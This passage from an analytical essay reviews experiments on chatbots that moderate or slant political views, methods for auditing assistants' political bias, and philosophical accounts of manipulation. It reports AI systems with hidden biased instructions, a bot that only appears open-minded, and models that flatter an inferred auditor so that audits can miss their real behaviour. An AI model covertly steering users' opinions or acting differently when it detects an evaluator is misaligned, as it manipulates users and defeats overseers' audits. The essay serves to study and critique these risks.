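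Walter concludes that people moderated their opinions because they learned something and trusted the source, but the evidence about learning is inconsistent. In one of the paper's analyses, people who said they learned more moderated more, and in another they moderated less, by the same amount. The measure of learning may be reversed in one of the two analyses.

Walter also found that people who heard more arguments from the bot moderated their opinions less, and suggests that the extra arguments put them off. But a bot that keeps arguing until someone agrees will use the most arguments on people who refuse to change their minds.

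The bot did little to reduce affective polarization. In the Ukraine experiment, people who had talked to the moderating bot said they could understand their opponents better, but they felt no warmer towards them and were no more likely to think they shared moral values. In the immigration experiment, belief in shared moral values rose by about 3 points out of 100, but neither understanding of opponents nor warmth towards them improved. When people could share a dollar with someone on the other side, those who had talked to the bot gave no more than anyone else.

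### Moderation as a side effect

A chatbot can also make opinions more moderate by arguing for the other side. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 argue against people's existing views in two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on politics in school classrooms with 1,819. People who wanted less immigration received arguments for more, and vice versa. A small push towards the other side brings most people closer to the middle, but the bots were not instructed to stop at the middle.

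The researchers compared four methods. GPT-4 wrote some people a single general message and others a message tailored to their age, religion, politics and other characteristics. It held a six-turn conversation with the rest, either arguing directly or using *motivational interviewing*. Therapists use this technique to help people find their own reasons to change, by asking about their experiences and conflicting beliefs. For these interviews, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to introduce no new arguments and to help people convince themselves of the position it had been given.

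Of the methods in these studies, motivational interviewing is the closest to an assistant that asks questions with a hidden conclusion in mind. It was often the least persuasive method, although Argyle and colleagues expected it to be the most persuasive. The methods generally moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with a message or chat about board games, but motivational interviewing had no detectable effect on opinions about immigration. Neither tailoring the message nor holding a conversation clearly did better than a single general message, although the experiments were large enough to detect differences of about two points.

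This is mildly reassuring about covert questioning, since six turns of it changed opinions no more than a single message did. But the experiments were run in May 2024 with a now-old model, and they measured opinions only immediately afterwards. If people remember reasons they found for themselves better than reasons they read, a later survey might have given a different ranking.

The researchers also asked whether people saw their opponents as reasonable and worthy of respect. People's views of their opponents improved only in the conversations about schools, where the bot often appealed to tolerance of diversity. On immigration, people moved closer to their opponents' position without thinking any better of them.

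The experiment in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, which lowered people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, also tested whether an AI can increase it. Some of the 1,968 participants talked to a version of GPT-4 instructed to strengthen their views on issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy. There was no sign that this made them more confident.

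People may have had little room to become more confident. Participants in Walter's immigration experiment, for example, rated their certainty at about 84 out of 100 before they began. The finding is also about people's confidence, not their positions. Explaining a policy lowers confidence too, usually without changing the opinion, so a bot that weakens beliefs might leave people as divided as before but less sure of their views.

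### Tone, surprise and role-play

Other researchers have looked for ways to reduce polarization by varying how politely the AI disagreed, which party it spoke for, or which side the person had to argue.

*Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, by Hruschka and Appel, reports two experiments with 1,035 American adults in early 2025. Participants rated their views on Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns and energy, and a chatbot then argued against each person's most extreme view. The chatbot was blunt with some participants, while with others it hedged its claims and acknowledged their points. One version of the hedging chatbot also asked questions and showed that it was listening. A comparison group talked to a chatbot about firefighters.

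In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that spoke as a Democrat or a Republican. They assigned the chatbot's party and opinion separately, so a Democrat might talk to a "Republican" who agreed with them or a fellow "Democrat" who disagreed. They compared these conversations with the kind people would find most familiar, in which a member of their own party agrees with them.

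*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) reports the debate experiment described earlier, in which people argued for or against their own view. Most of the 527 participants debated an AI that took the other side, and a few wrote an essay alone. The recruitment notice described the study as data collection for training AI. Participants learned only at the end that the researchers were measuring changes in their attitudes.

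The immediate results differed in which kind of polarization changed.

| Conversation | People's own positions | Feelings about the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt counterarguments (Hruschka and Appel) | Less extreme | No warmer towards opponents, and possibly colder |
| Counterarguments from a bot that acknowledged their points and listened | Less extreme, by about the same amount | Warmer towards opponents |
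| Agreement from the other party (Kim and colleagues) | No change | Gap in warmth between the parties 5.3 points smaller, out of 100 |
| Disagreement from their own party | No change | Gap in warmth 3.1 points smaller |
| Defending their own view against an AI (Zhu and colleagues) | Moved towards the other side | Gap between opinions of the two sides smaller |
| Arguing against their own view with an AI | Moved less | Gap shrank less |

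In Hruschka and Appel's experiments, a rude bot's arguments made people's opinions less extreme as effectively as a considerate bot's did. The bot's manner did affect how people felt about their opponents. Politeness alone made them no warmer than a chat about firefighters did, so the questions and other signs of listening seem to have mattered.

The effect on positions was modest, at roughly 0.3 points on an extremity scale from 0 to 5. Average extremity fell by about 0.6 points across all groups, so people who had talked about firefighters must have become less extreme too. This was probably regression to the mean, because the researchers had picked each person's most extreme answer out of four.

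People who chatted with the listening bot were also more willing to talk to a human who disagreed with them than people who chatted with the blunt one. Hruschka and Appel attribute this partly to how humble the bot seemed, which they measured with statements such as "The AI is willing to learn from others." But the bot was instructed to argue against people whatever they said, so if people became more open because it seemed open, they were responding to a false impression.

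Kim and colleagues measured affective polarization by subtracting people's warmth towards the other party from their warmth towards their own. When a member of the other party agreed with them, people mainly became warmer towards that party. When a member of their own party disagreed with them, they mainly became colder towards their own party. Both changes count as less affective polarization on this measure, but few people who want friendlier politics want the second. People also saw the parties as closer together on the issue, by 9.6 points after agreement from the other party and 4.6 points after disagreement from their own.

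People got these new impressions of the parties from a chatbot whose opinion the researchers had assigned at random. Many people exaggerate how extreme the other party is, so the change may have corrected a mistake. But the "Republican" chatbot would have agreed with a Democrat even on an issue where hardly any real Republicans do. Nearly all the effects had disappeared a month later, and people found these conversations less satisfying than ones in which their own side agreed with them.

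Defending one's own view worked better than arguing against it. Zhu and colleagues had expected the opposite, which is what happens in classroom debates. People who defended their view against the AI also moved further than those who defended it in an essay, although only 58 people wrote essays of either kind. People who argued against their own view with an AI ended up understanding the other side's perspective less than those who did so in an essay, perhaps because they were busy answering an opponent who made their own usual arguments. A cooperative discussion worked better than a debate for people arguing against their own view.

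One result suggests that making opinions more moderate may not always be good for democracy. Among people who argued for their own side, those who talked to an AI moved further towards the other side than those who wrote an essay, but their support for democratic norms fell compared with that of the essay group.

### Whether moderation is a different kind of persuasion

Most of these chatbots ran on models that are now dated, and AI has become much more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. On British policy questions, AI moved people's agreement by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for elite debaters, who had prepared and included four world champions. AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply.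 When it had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters the researchers had coached. The total number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied. Most of the effect faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, but an assistant that people use every day could renew it.

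A bot this persuasive could promote moderate or partisan views. An operator would only have to change the target of Walter's bot from 4 to 7 and rewrite its arguments to match, and it would campaign for more aid to Ukraine. Walter acknowledges that partisan groups or foreign adversaries could use the same techniques.

There is some evidence that AI can moderate people's views more easily than it can make them more extreme. GPT-4 failed to strengthen people's confidence in their views, and Walter's validating bot made few people more extreme. But a campaign can win by converting its opponents, without making its supporters more extreme. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI.

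A better argument for treating moderation differently is that it need not favour either side, whereas an ordinary campaign tries to move everybody in one direction. In Walter's Ukraine experiment, the average score of liberals who talked to the moderating bot fell from 4.70 to 4.53, and that of conservatives rose from 2.84 to 2.95. These changes partly cancelled out, so the public as a whole would have wanted nearly the same policy as before.

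This balance depends on having similar numbers of people on each side. Suppose that 80 people out of 100 rate a policy 6 and the other 20 rate it 2. Their average is 5.2. If a bot moves everyone 0.4 points towards the midpoint, the average becomes

0.8 × 5.6 + 0.2 × 2.4 = 4.96

Support has fallen, although the bot treated both sides identically. On any issue where most people agree, a moderating bot helps the minority.

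The midpoint is also less neutral than it looks. Walter argues that the centre of the scale is a natural reference point because people agree that less polarization would be good but disagree as soon as anyone names a position. In an earlier draft, Walter called the choice debatable and defended it on the grounds that people tend to prefer the status quo and that 4 was the most popular answer. But 4 meant keeping aid at its current level, which is itself a policy. If the government had been giving twice as much aid, the bot would have been trying to persuade people to support that amount.

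Moderate opinions are not better on every issue. Hruschka and Appel say that reducing polarization is not a worthwhile goal when one side holds racist or sexist views, and may not be when a minority is struggling for equal recognition. They chose their four issues with this in mind. Anyone operating a bot that makes opinions more moderate would also have to choose which issues it should cover, and people would disagree about that choice.

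For the person in the conversation, moderation hardly differs from other persuasion. Suppose the woman who rates cap and trade at 6 talks to a bot instructed to move her to 4. Whether her reasons are good or bad, the bot will look for arguments against the policy, just as an opponent's bot would. The main difference is that it would stop at 4. If the evidence supports a 6, moving her to 4 will leave her with a less justified opinion.

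Moderation therefore differs from other persuasion mainly in its target, and sometimes in its effect on the public as a whole. It matters more whether an assistant has a conclusion set in advance. An assistant that helps the woman work out how permits are traded, or shows her the best arguments on both sides, can succeed even if she ends up at 7, whereas that result would be a failure for Walter's bot.

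## How the choice of questions can favour one side

Walter's bots had to argue to move people towards the middle, so anyone who read the conversations could see which way they were pushing. An assistant that only asks people to explain policies leaves less evidence of any bias. It can be polite and assert nothing, but still favour one side by choosing whom to question, which policy to ask about and how to word the questions.

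### Questioning only the supporters

Suppose 1,000 people rate a policy on the seven-point scale, 500 at 6 and 500 at 2, for an average of 4. Suppose also that everyone who tries to explain the policy moves 0.13 points towards the midpoint. That figure is the contested 2013 estimate, so the example illustrates the arithmetic and does not predict what would happen.

If the assistant questions everyone, supporters move to 5.87 and opponents to 2.13, and the average stays where it was:

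0.5 × 5.87 + 0.5 × 2.13 = 4

If it questions only the supporters, the average falls:

0.5 × 5.87 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.935

The policy has lost a little support, although the assistant said nothing against it. No supporter could detect this from their own conversation, because they cannot see that opponents had no such conversation. The operator could even advertise the result as a reduction in polarization, since average extremity has fallen from 2 to 1.935 and the distance between the two sides has shrunk from 4 points to 3.87. Only the average position shows that the opponents' side gained.

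The assistant can shift the average even if it questions people on both sides. If it questions a share *s* of the supporters and a share *o* of the opponents, the average changes by 0.065 × (*o* − *s*). Questioning 60% of supporters and 40% of opponents would lower the average by 0.013 points, which nobody would notice.

These shifts are tiny, and the true shifts may be zero. But an assistant that questioned only supporters of a policy would probably make them slightly less sure that they understand it, while opponents stayed as sure as before. It is unclear whether supporters would then campaign or vote differently.

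### Reforms that need explaining and arrangements that don't

An assistant can apply the same rule to everybody and still question one side more. Suppose it asks for an explanation whenever someone proposes a new policy. A woman who wants cap and trade has to explain how permits reduce emissions. Her neighbour is happy with the present pollution rules, so the assistant never asks him to explain how they work. He may understand them no better than she understands permits, but nothing prompts him to find that out.

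This bias can favour either the left or the right. Where cap and trade is already law, an assistant following the same rule would question people who want to abolish it, but not its supporters.

The 2013 experiments had a similar gap, because participants had to explain reforms such as a national flat tax but not the existing income tax. Supporters and opponents of the flat tax both had to explain it, so the experiments did not single out one side. Still, if people who can't explain a reform conclude that it is risky, asking only about reforms would push everyone towards keeping things as they are, though nobody appears to have tested this.

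Existing arrangements have a track record, so people can judge them by their results without knowing how they work, whereas the case for a reform rests on a prediction. This is a fair reason for an assistant to question reforms harder, but it doesn't justify questioning only reforms. The track record may be poor, and long familiarity is one reason people think they understand things they can't explain, such as how a zipper works. An assistant could avoid favouring existing arrangements by asking how the present one works and then what the reform would change.

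Wording can also make a question favour one side. For a test of its own models, described below, OpenAI wrote questions about the US border from several political positions. The neutral one is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. A mildly conservative one is "What are the biggest costs of an open US border with Mexico?" OpenAI wrote these for users to ask ChatGPT, but an assistant could ask a user the same questions. The question about costs doesn't claim that open borders are good or bad, but anyone who answers it will be thinking about their costs.

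### Chatbots with a hidden slant

No experiment has isolated the effect of slanted questions. The closest evidence comes from chatbots that slanted their statements, mainly through what they emphasised. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats do two tasks with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Hidden instructions made the model liberal for some participants, conservative for others and neutral for the rest. Participants did not know it might be biased.

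In the first task, people gave their opinions on two obscure topics, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve), before and after asking the chatbot about them. Most began by asking what the topic was. Democrats became more favourable to conservative topics after talking to the conservative bot than after talking to the neutral one, and Republicans became less favourable after talking to the liberal bot. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative bot reduced support in both parties. The liberal bot had no more effect on these topics than the neutral bot, because the neutral bot also moved both parties in the liberal direction.

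In the second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans, and discussed their budget with the bot. Democrats who talked to the conservative bot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal bot raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. These are large changes for a conversation that averaged about five exchanges, but the budget was imaginary and the researchers did not follow up with participants afterwards.

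In the budget conversations, Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between the bots in their use of persuasion techniques such as repetition or appeals to authority. The bots did differ in which aspects of the budget they brought up, with the conservative one talking more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. An assistant could direct attention in the same way by asking how a budget keeps people safe or how it treats the poor. But these bots also gave advice, and nearly half of the participants asked them for an opinion, so the study can't show how much the choice of subject alone would have swayed people.

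About half of the people who talked to a biased bot recognized that it was biased, and it influenced them as much as it influenced those who didn't. Knowing about AI seemed to offer some protection, and Fisher told GeekWire that AI education "could be a robust way to mitigate these effects". The evidence for this is thin, because participants rated their own knowledge and the clearest result was for one party on one type of topic. The paper also describes AI knowledge as a control variable, which on its own would show whether knowledgeable people's opinions changed differently overall, not whether a biased bot moved them less. Fisher and colleagues call the finding hypothesis-generating.

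People are more likely to seek this kind of help on obscure topics. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people mostly asked its assistant, Claude, for information, but were much more likely to want help deciding in low-profile contests such as judicial races and ballot measures.

Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, tested chatbots on US defence spending, a subject on which people already had views. Before and after talking to one of three bots, the 336 people in the analysis rated how much they wanted the US to spend, on a scale from 1 to 8. Average ratings fell by 0.44 with the bot that favoured cutting the budget, rose by 0.18 with the one that favoured raising it, and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one.

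The three bots differed in more than framing, because two had instructions to "persuasively convince the user". The paper still presents this as a test of whether framing alone can change minds, on the grounds that all three were to use the same accurate facts. Its summary also says that both persuasive bots shifted people's views compared with the neutral bot, but only the one that favoured more spending did so significantly (p = .009, against p = .41 for the other).

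The neutral bot is the most relevant here because it was instructed to guide people with balanced questions. Support for defence spending fell in that group too, though not significantly. Many of its users ended up talking about schools and health care. If the bot had raised these as other uses for the money, even its balanced questions suggested which alternatives people should weigh against defence spending. The fall could equally have come from people rating their support twice.

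Wise and colleagues also report that bots with opposing values often backfired, but most of the liberals they count as examples had not changed their position. About 11% of liberals wanted less spending after talking to the bot that argued for more, compared with 13% after talking to the neutral one.

### Lopsided questions that nobody planned

The slant in these experiments was deliberate. An assistant could also develop one through its training, without anyone intending it.

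The text a model learns from may be one source of bias in the questions it asks. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) measured how well ten models predicted the writing and speeches of different parties. They scored party families from 0 to 4 on how well the models predicted their manifestos, where equal treatment would give every family 2. Averaged over the models, social-democratic parties scored about 3.1, conservative parties 2.6, and nationalist and radical-right parties 0.6. Later training to follow instructions hardly changed the pattern. An assistant that looks for missing steps might therefore fill in the gaps in a familiar argument but ask about the same gaps in an unfamiliar one. Lerner and Yvon did not test this.

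An assistant's questions can also favour one side because of which claims it treats as doubtful. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) reports that reward models trained only to recognize true statements tended to favour left-leaning ones. Reward models score a language model's answers during training so that it learns which to prefer. If an assistant had a similar tendency and asked a follow-up question whenever a claim looked doubtful, it would question conservatives more. Some of those doubts could be justified, and an assistant that overlooked false claims to keep its questions equal would also be failing its users.

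User ratings can also distort training. Fulay and colleagues found a left-leaning bias in reward models trained on people's preferences as well. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which people trusted and preferred chatbots that validated their opinions. People who prefer validation will probably give low ratings to an assistant that keeps asking them how policies work. Training on those ratings would teach the assistant to ask fewer of these questions, especially of whichever group rates it lowest.

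User ratings could also be part of the remedy. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research in which users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models, and the researchers suggest that companies measure these perceptions and adjust their models. This may work for slanted answers, because users can read them, but a person whose views the assistant never questions has nothing to rate.

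The direction of any slant is hard to guess in advance, so somebody has to check what a particular assistant does on particular policies. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 AI-written texts on 107 Swedish issues, in which only Grok stood out from the middle. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), the models that leaned most to the left or right on gun control were not the ones that did so on immigration.

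### How to audit the questions

AI companies already test their models for political bias, mostly by grading answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposite sides. Another model judges whether both replies are equally helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with the questions on each topic written from five political positions. The test penalizes replies that dismiss the user's view or cover only one side.

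Neither test counts the questions a model asks, and Anthropic's evaluates only one reply at a time. But an auditor could adapt the matched pairs. The auditor would first choose policies from each side that are about equally complicated and familiar, such as a higher minimum wage and a lower corporate tax. Simulated users would then support or oppose each policy, giving equally incomplete explanations. One might say that higher wages mean more spending, and another that lower taxes mean more investment. Some users should defend the present minimum wage or tax rate, to show whether the assistant questions only reforms.

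The auditor would record how often the assistant asks for an explanation, how many follow-up questions it asks and when it stops. To measure difficulty, a separate group could try to answer the questions without knowing which users had received them. If 50% of the group can answer the questions put to one side and 30% can answer those put to the other, the assistant is asking the second side harder questions, even if it asks both sides the same number.

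An auditor would need about 1,600 conversations per side to have an 80% chance of detecting that an assistant questions 52.5% of people on one side and 47.5% on the other. Software can run these conversations cheaply.

Measuring the effect on opinions would cost much more because it requires human participants. The auditor would randomly assign supporters and opponents to the assistant or to a comparison task, then track their average position and how extreme their positions are. If individual changes in position had a standard deviation of one point, detecting the 0.065-point shift in the example would take about 3,700 people in each group.

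A shift in opinion would not prove bias, since people may have learned something that favours one side. One possible check is to compare it with the shift in deliberative polls, where members of the public discuss an issue at length. *DeliberationBench* (2026) makes this comparison for conversations with AI, and opinions tended to move in the same direction in both. A shift that informed citizens also make after discussion is less worrying than one they don't, although an assistant could still produce it by unfair means.

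### What the audit would miss

An assistant may treat simulated users differently from real ones. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models standard political questionnaires, and all six leaned left. When the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, all six moved right of centre on questions that divide the parties. When asked who was probably questioning them, the models usually described a researcher or pollster. An assistant might likewise question an obvious auditor fairly but question other people differently.

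An assistant may also remember its users. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same questions with memory on and off, just before the 2026 midterms. In preliminary results, answers with memory leaned slightly more towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. The difference seemed to come from emphasis, since ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate. An auditor who uses a blank account for every conversation would miss this effect.

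The results would also hold only for the system instructions in use at the time, and an operator could pass the audit and change the instructions afterwards. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) instructed seven models to adopt 12 ideological personas and found that some shifted much more than others.

Even the grading and the choice of policies involve judgement. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair of replies as even-handed when one had politely avoided the request. People will also disagree about whether a minimum wage and a corporate tax are a fair match. An average across many policies can hide opposite slants on two of them.

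The simplest way for a campaign to favour its own side would be to take an assistant that questions everyone fairly and advertise it only to its opponents' supporters. The audit would find nothing wrong with any conversation, but the average would still fall as it did in the example. To detect this, an auditor would need to know who was invited to talk to the assistant, and only the operator may have that information.

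## When questioning becomes manipulation

A campaign that sends a fair-minded assistant only to its opponents' supporters treats the two sides unequally. Whether it also manipulates the people who answer depends on what manipulation is. Philosophers mostly agree that manipulation is neither rational persuasion, which openly offers people reasons they can weigh, nor coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable choice. Asking the supporter of cap and trade to explain the policy is also neither, because the request gives her no argument against the policy and she is free to ignore it.

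### What philosophers mean by manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. It gives the example of somebody who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who parade fine martinis in front of the drinker are tempting the drinker, but this isn't manipulation, because the drinker can see what they are doing and decide how to respond. Other friends, who know that the drinker worries about gaining weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where the drinker will probably see them. The articles are accurate, and they lead the drinker to a decision that the drinker agrees is better. The paper still calls this manipulation, because the friends interfered with the decision in secret.

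An influence can be hidden in this sense even when people can see it. Smokers who see a graphic warning on a cigarette packet assume that health officials want to discourage smoking. If they learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the warnings so that people would drink instead, they would rightly feel manipulated, because a normally reliable assumption had misled them. People asked how permits work make a similar assumption, that the questioner wants to know what they think or to help them understand.

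The usual objection is that some manipulation happens in the open. The philosopher Anne Barnhill gives the example of a father who keeps telling his daughter that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she visits New York. The daughter cancels the trip, even though she may know exactly what he is doing. Susser and colleagues reply that a guilt trip is coercion if the person cannot resist it, and that a person who could have resisted but did not was persuaded by bad reasons. This reply preserves the definition, but it is a stretch to say that a father who only talked about his worries might have coerced his daughter.

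In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) judges an influence mainly by where it is meant to lead, and much less by its method. Ideally, people's beliefs are true and they attend to the relevant ones, their desires follow what they think they have most reason to do, and their emotions suit the situation. Manipulating people means trying to move them away from these ideals. Describing starving children in vivid detail can therefore be honest moral persuasion if the speaker thinks the listener is giving the children's suffering too little weight. Noggle also lists leading questions among the ways to mislead somebody without stating anything false.

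On Noggle's account, people manipulate only when they try to produce a belief, desire or emotion that they themselves consider faulty, just as they lie only when they assert something they don't believe. This seems to let sincere people off too easily. An advertiser who believed an advertisement's claims would not be manipulating anyone, however little the advertisement appealed to reason. Noggle accepts this result and compares the advertiser to an eccentric who preaches that the earth is flat and is wrong but not lying. The advertiser may still be doing something wrong, but it isn't manipulation. The reply is consistent, but it means that nobody can tell whether an assistant manipulates people without knowing what its operator believes.

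A third idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of subliminal advertising, which would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine. But if "bypass" is taken literally, the definition covers hardly any everyday manipulation, because flattery, exaggeration and guilt trips all enter into people's thinking. If "bypass" includes every influence that isn't strictly rational, dressing well for a job interview is manipulation too.

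The best reply is to drop the word "bypass". Massimo Renzo, whose work the encyclopedia describes, argues that manipulators use people's reasoning. They interfere with someone's attempt to respond to the reasons that person has, so that the person does the wrong thing, or does the right thing for the wrong reason. This change matters for requests to explain a policy, which make people think harder than most political messages do. Such a request could almost never be manipulative if manipulation literally had to bypass reasoning, but on Renzo's account it could be, if someone designed it to make people reason badly.

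In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk proposes that manipulation is "careless" influence. A manipulator wants somebody to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons for doing so. The test is whether the manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it revealed no reasons. Klenk gets the answer backwards when applying this test to a meditation app, but the definition is clear. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) calls this the indifference view, because "careless" wrongly suggested that manipulators are sloppy. On this view, a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because they win votes is manipulating those voters.

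This definition covers many people, including most sellers and many parents of small children. Klenk replies that manipulation is not always wrong, so a definition can include innocent cases. That is fair, but it makes the label less useful. If ordinary selling is manipulation, we learn little about whether anyone should object to an assistant by calling it manipulative. Klenk acknowledges that it remains a challenge to avoid classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

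### Systems that may have no intentions

All these accounts grew out of cases of one person influencing another. An AI system might learn to manipulate people without anybody wanting it to, and it may not have intentions in the ordinary sense. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) therefore breaks manipulation down into incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It does not combine these into a single definition, because each has its own problems.

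A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward in training. If a company rewarded an assistant whenever a user's opinion ended up closer to the midpoint, the assistant would have an incentive to ask whatever questions produced that result, including some that nobody at the company had thought of. But training does not always teach a system to act on its incentives. Carroll and colleagues therefore say that a system intends an effect if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. This definition leaves open whether the system has a mind, and it does not excuse the designers.

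Researchers have no agreed way to measure such intent. But if they ignored it, they would have to call a system manipulative for harm it caused once by chance. Carroll and colleagues describe a promising approach, which is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts. An auditor could simulate users whose views become more extreme whenever they explain a policy. If the assistant stopped asking these users for explanations and switched to something that did moderate them, it would appear to be pursuing moderation. If it kept asking, moderation would be a less likely objective.

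Covertness is also hard to define, since most users have little idea how an AI system works. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they do not. The claim about coercion seems too strong, because a user can notice that an assistant is campaigning, resent it and close the window.

To judge whether a system harmed someone, researchers can compare what happened to that person with what would have happened without the system. This comparison is of little use for political opinions. It may show that a user would have stayed at 6 on an opinion scale if the assistant had not moved her to 5, but not which position is better for her.

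Klenk drops intention and looks at what a system is for. A video site's recommendations may function to keep people watching. If the system's selection of videos doesn't depend at all on whether people have reasons to watch them, its influence is manipulative on the indifference view, whatever its designers intended. The same would be true of an assistant that selected its questions only by how much they changed opinions.

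### Nudges and boosts

A *nudge* changes how a choice is presented so that people tend to choose differently, without removing any options or significantly changing their cost. The standard example is a cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level. A *boost* builds a skill for making one's own decisions, such as reading medical statistics. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff set out the contrast in 2017. People will probably go back to their old lunches if the cafeteria moves the fruit, but someone who has learned to read medical statistics can still use that skill after the lessons end. Boosts also need people's cooperation, because nobody can learn a skill without taking part.

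Asking people to explain a policy has features of both a nudge and a boost. It resembles a boost in that people have to work at it and can refuse, as the many who dropped out of the experiments did. But answering one question about carbon permits does not teach a general skill. The request would be a boost if people learned to try explaining a policy, unprompted, the next time they felt sure about one. Neither the experiments on explaining policies nor the study of intellectual humility tested whether people learn to do this.

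For now, a single request works more like a nudge if its purpose is to change an opinion, although the evidence suggests the nudge is weak. To offer a boost, an assistant would explain the method, let people choose the policy and encourage them to try the method on views they dislike as well as those they hold. The assistant would also have succeeded if people went on to use the method without it.

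Susser and colleagues say that nudges are manipulative if they are hidden and exploit a weakness in how people decide, but that many nudges openly correct a weakness instead. Asking someone to explain how a policy works can therefore be a nudge without being manipulative. It can correct overconfidence, which is one such weakness, but somebody could then exploit the person's loss of confidence.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum give two versions of the hidden-influence account in companion articles. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they define online manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities. In *Online Manipulation*, they say that, strictly, the influence only has to be hidden. An assistant that hides its purpose but only corrects people's overconfidence would count as manipulative under the second definition, but perhaps not under the first.

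### Five ways to ask the same question

Suppose an assistant asks the woman how the cap leads a power station to burn less coal, using the same words in each of the five cases below. In the first two, the assistant wants to help her check her understanding. In the other three, its operator wants her to hold a more moderate opinion.

| Circumstances | Hidden influence | Leading astray, by the operator's own standards | Bypassing reason, taken literally | Indifference to reasons |
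|---|---|---|---|---|
| She asks the assistant to challenge her | No | No | No | No |
| The assistant asks unprompted and says why | No | No | No | No |
| It asks in order to moderate her and hides that aim | Yes | Only if the operator thinks her new doubt is unwarranted | No | Yes, if any effective method would have done |
| It hides the aim and questions only supporters | Yes | Probably | No | Almost certainly |
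| It discloses the aim but relies on embarrassment | No | Yes, if the operator thinks the embarrassment is undeserved | No | Yes |

In the first case she has agreed to the influence in advance. Carroll and colleagues compare this kind of consent to asking a recommender system for help learning more mathematics. But someone who asks for a challenge to her views on climate policy has not agreed to let the assistant move her towards a particular party.

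The second case applies only if the stated reason is true and complete. An assistant belongs in the third row if it says "I'd like to help you check your understanding" while an operator counts how many supporters it has converted.

The fourth case is worse than the third on most of these accounts. This is least clear on Noggle's account, because each supporter may come away with a doubt that the operator considers reasonable. But if the operator thinks that opponents understand the policy no better, it has arranged for supporters' ignorance to count against the policy while opponents' ignorance goes unnoticed. If the operator knows that this ignorance is no reason to prefer one side, it is trying to make supporters give their ignorance more weight than it deserves.

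In the fifth case, the assistant might say that it would like her to take a more moderate view, and that a person with such a strong opinion ought to be able to explain the policy. Nothing is hidden, so Susser and colleagues would have to treat this like the guilt trip. On the indifference view it is manipulative, because she learns nothing about carbon permits from being embarrassed. Noggle's account gives the same result if the operator knows from the research that most people can't explain most policies, because the operator can then hardly believe that she has anything special to be ashamed of.

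According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a book Noggle published in 2025 treats manipulation as getting people to make mistakes, including giving in against their own better judgement. If the woman still thinks the policy deserves a 6 but says 5 to escape an awkward conversation, she has made this kind of mistake, even though she has no false beliefs. *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2026) returns to the main elements of the theory.

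If "bypassing reason" is taken literally, the answer is "no" in every row, which is a good reason to reject the literal version as a complete account. Renzo's version fits the differences between the cases much better because it allows for someone who makes a person think and also arranges for the thinking to go wrong.

### The assistant that hides its aim

The accounts differ most on the third case, which is also the most realistic. A company or public body might sincerely believe that people are too sure of themselves, and decide not to mention that its friendly questions are meant to calm them down.

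On the hidden-influence view, this is manipulation even if the motive is good. It closely resembles the case of the friends who posted articles about calories. The information the woman learns is true, and she might even be glad of the result, but she decides without knowing that somebody is trying to bring it about.

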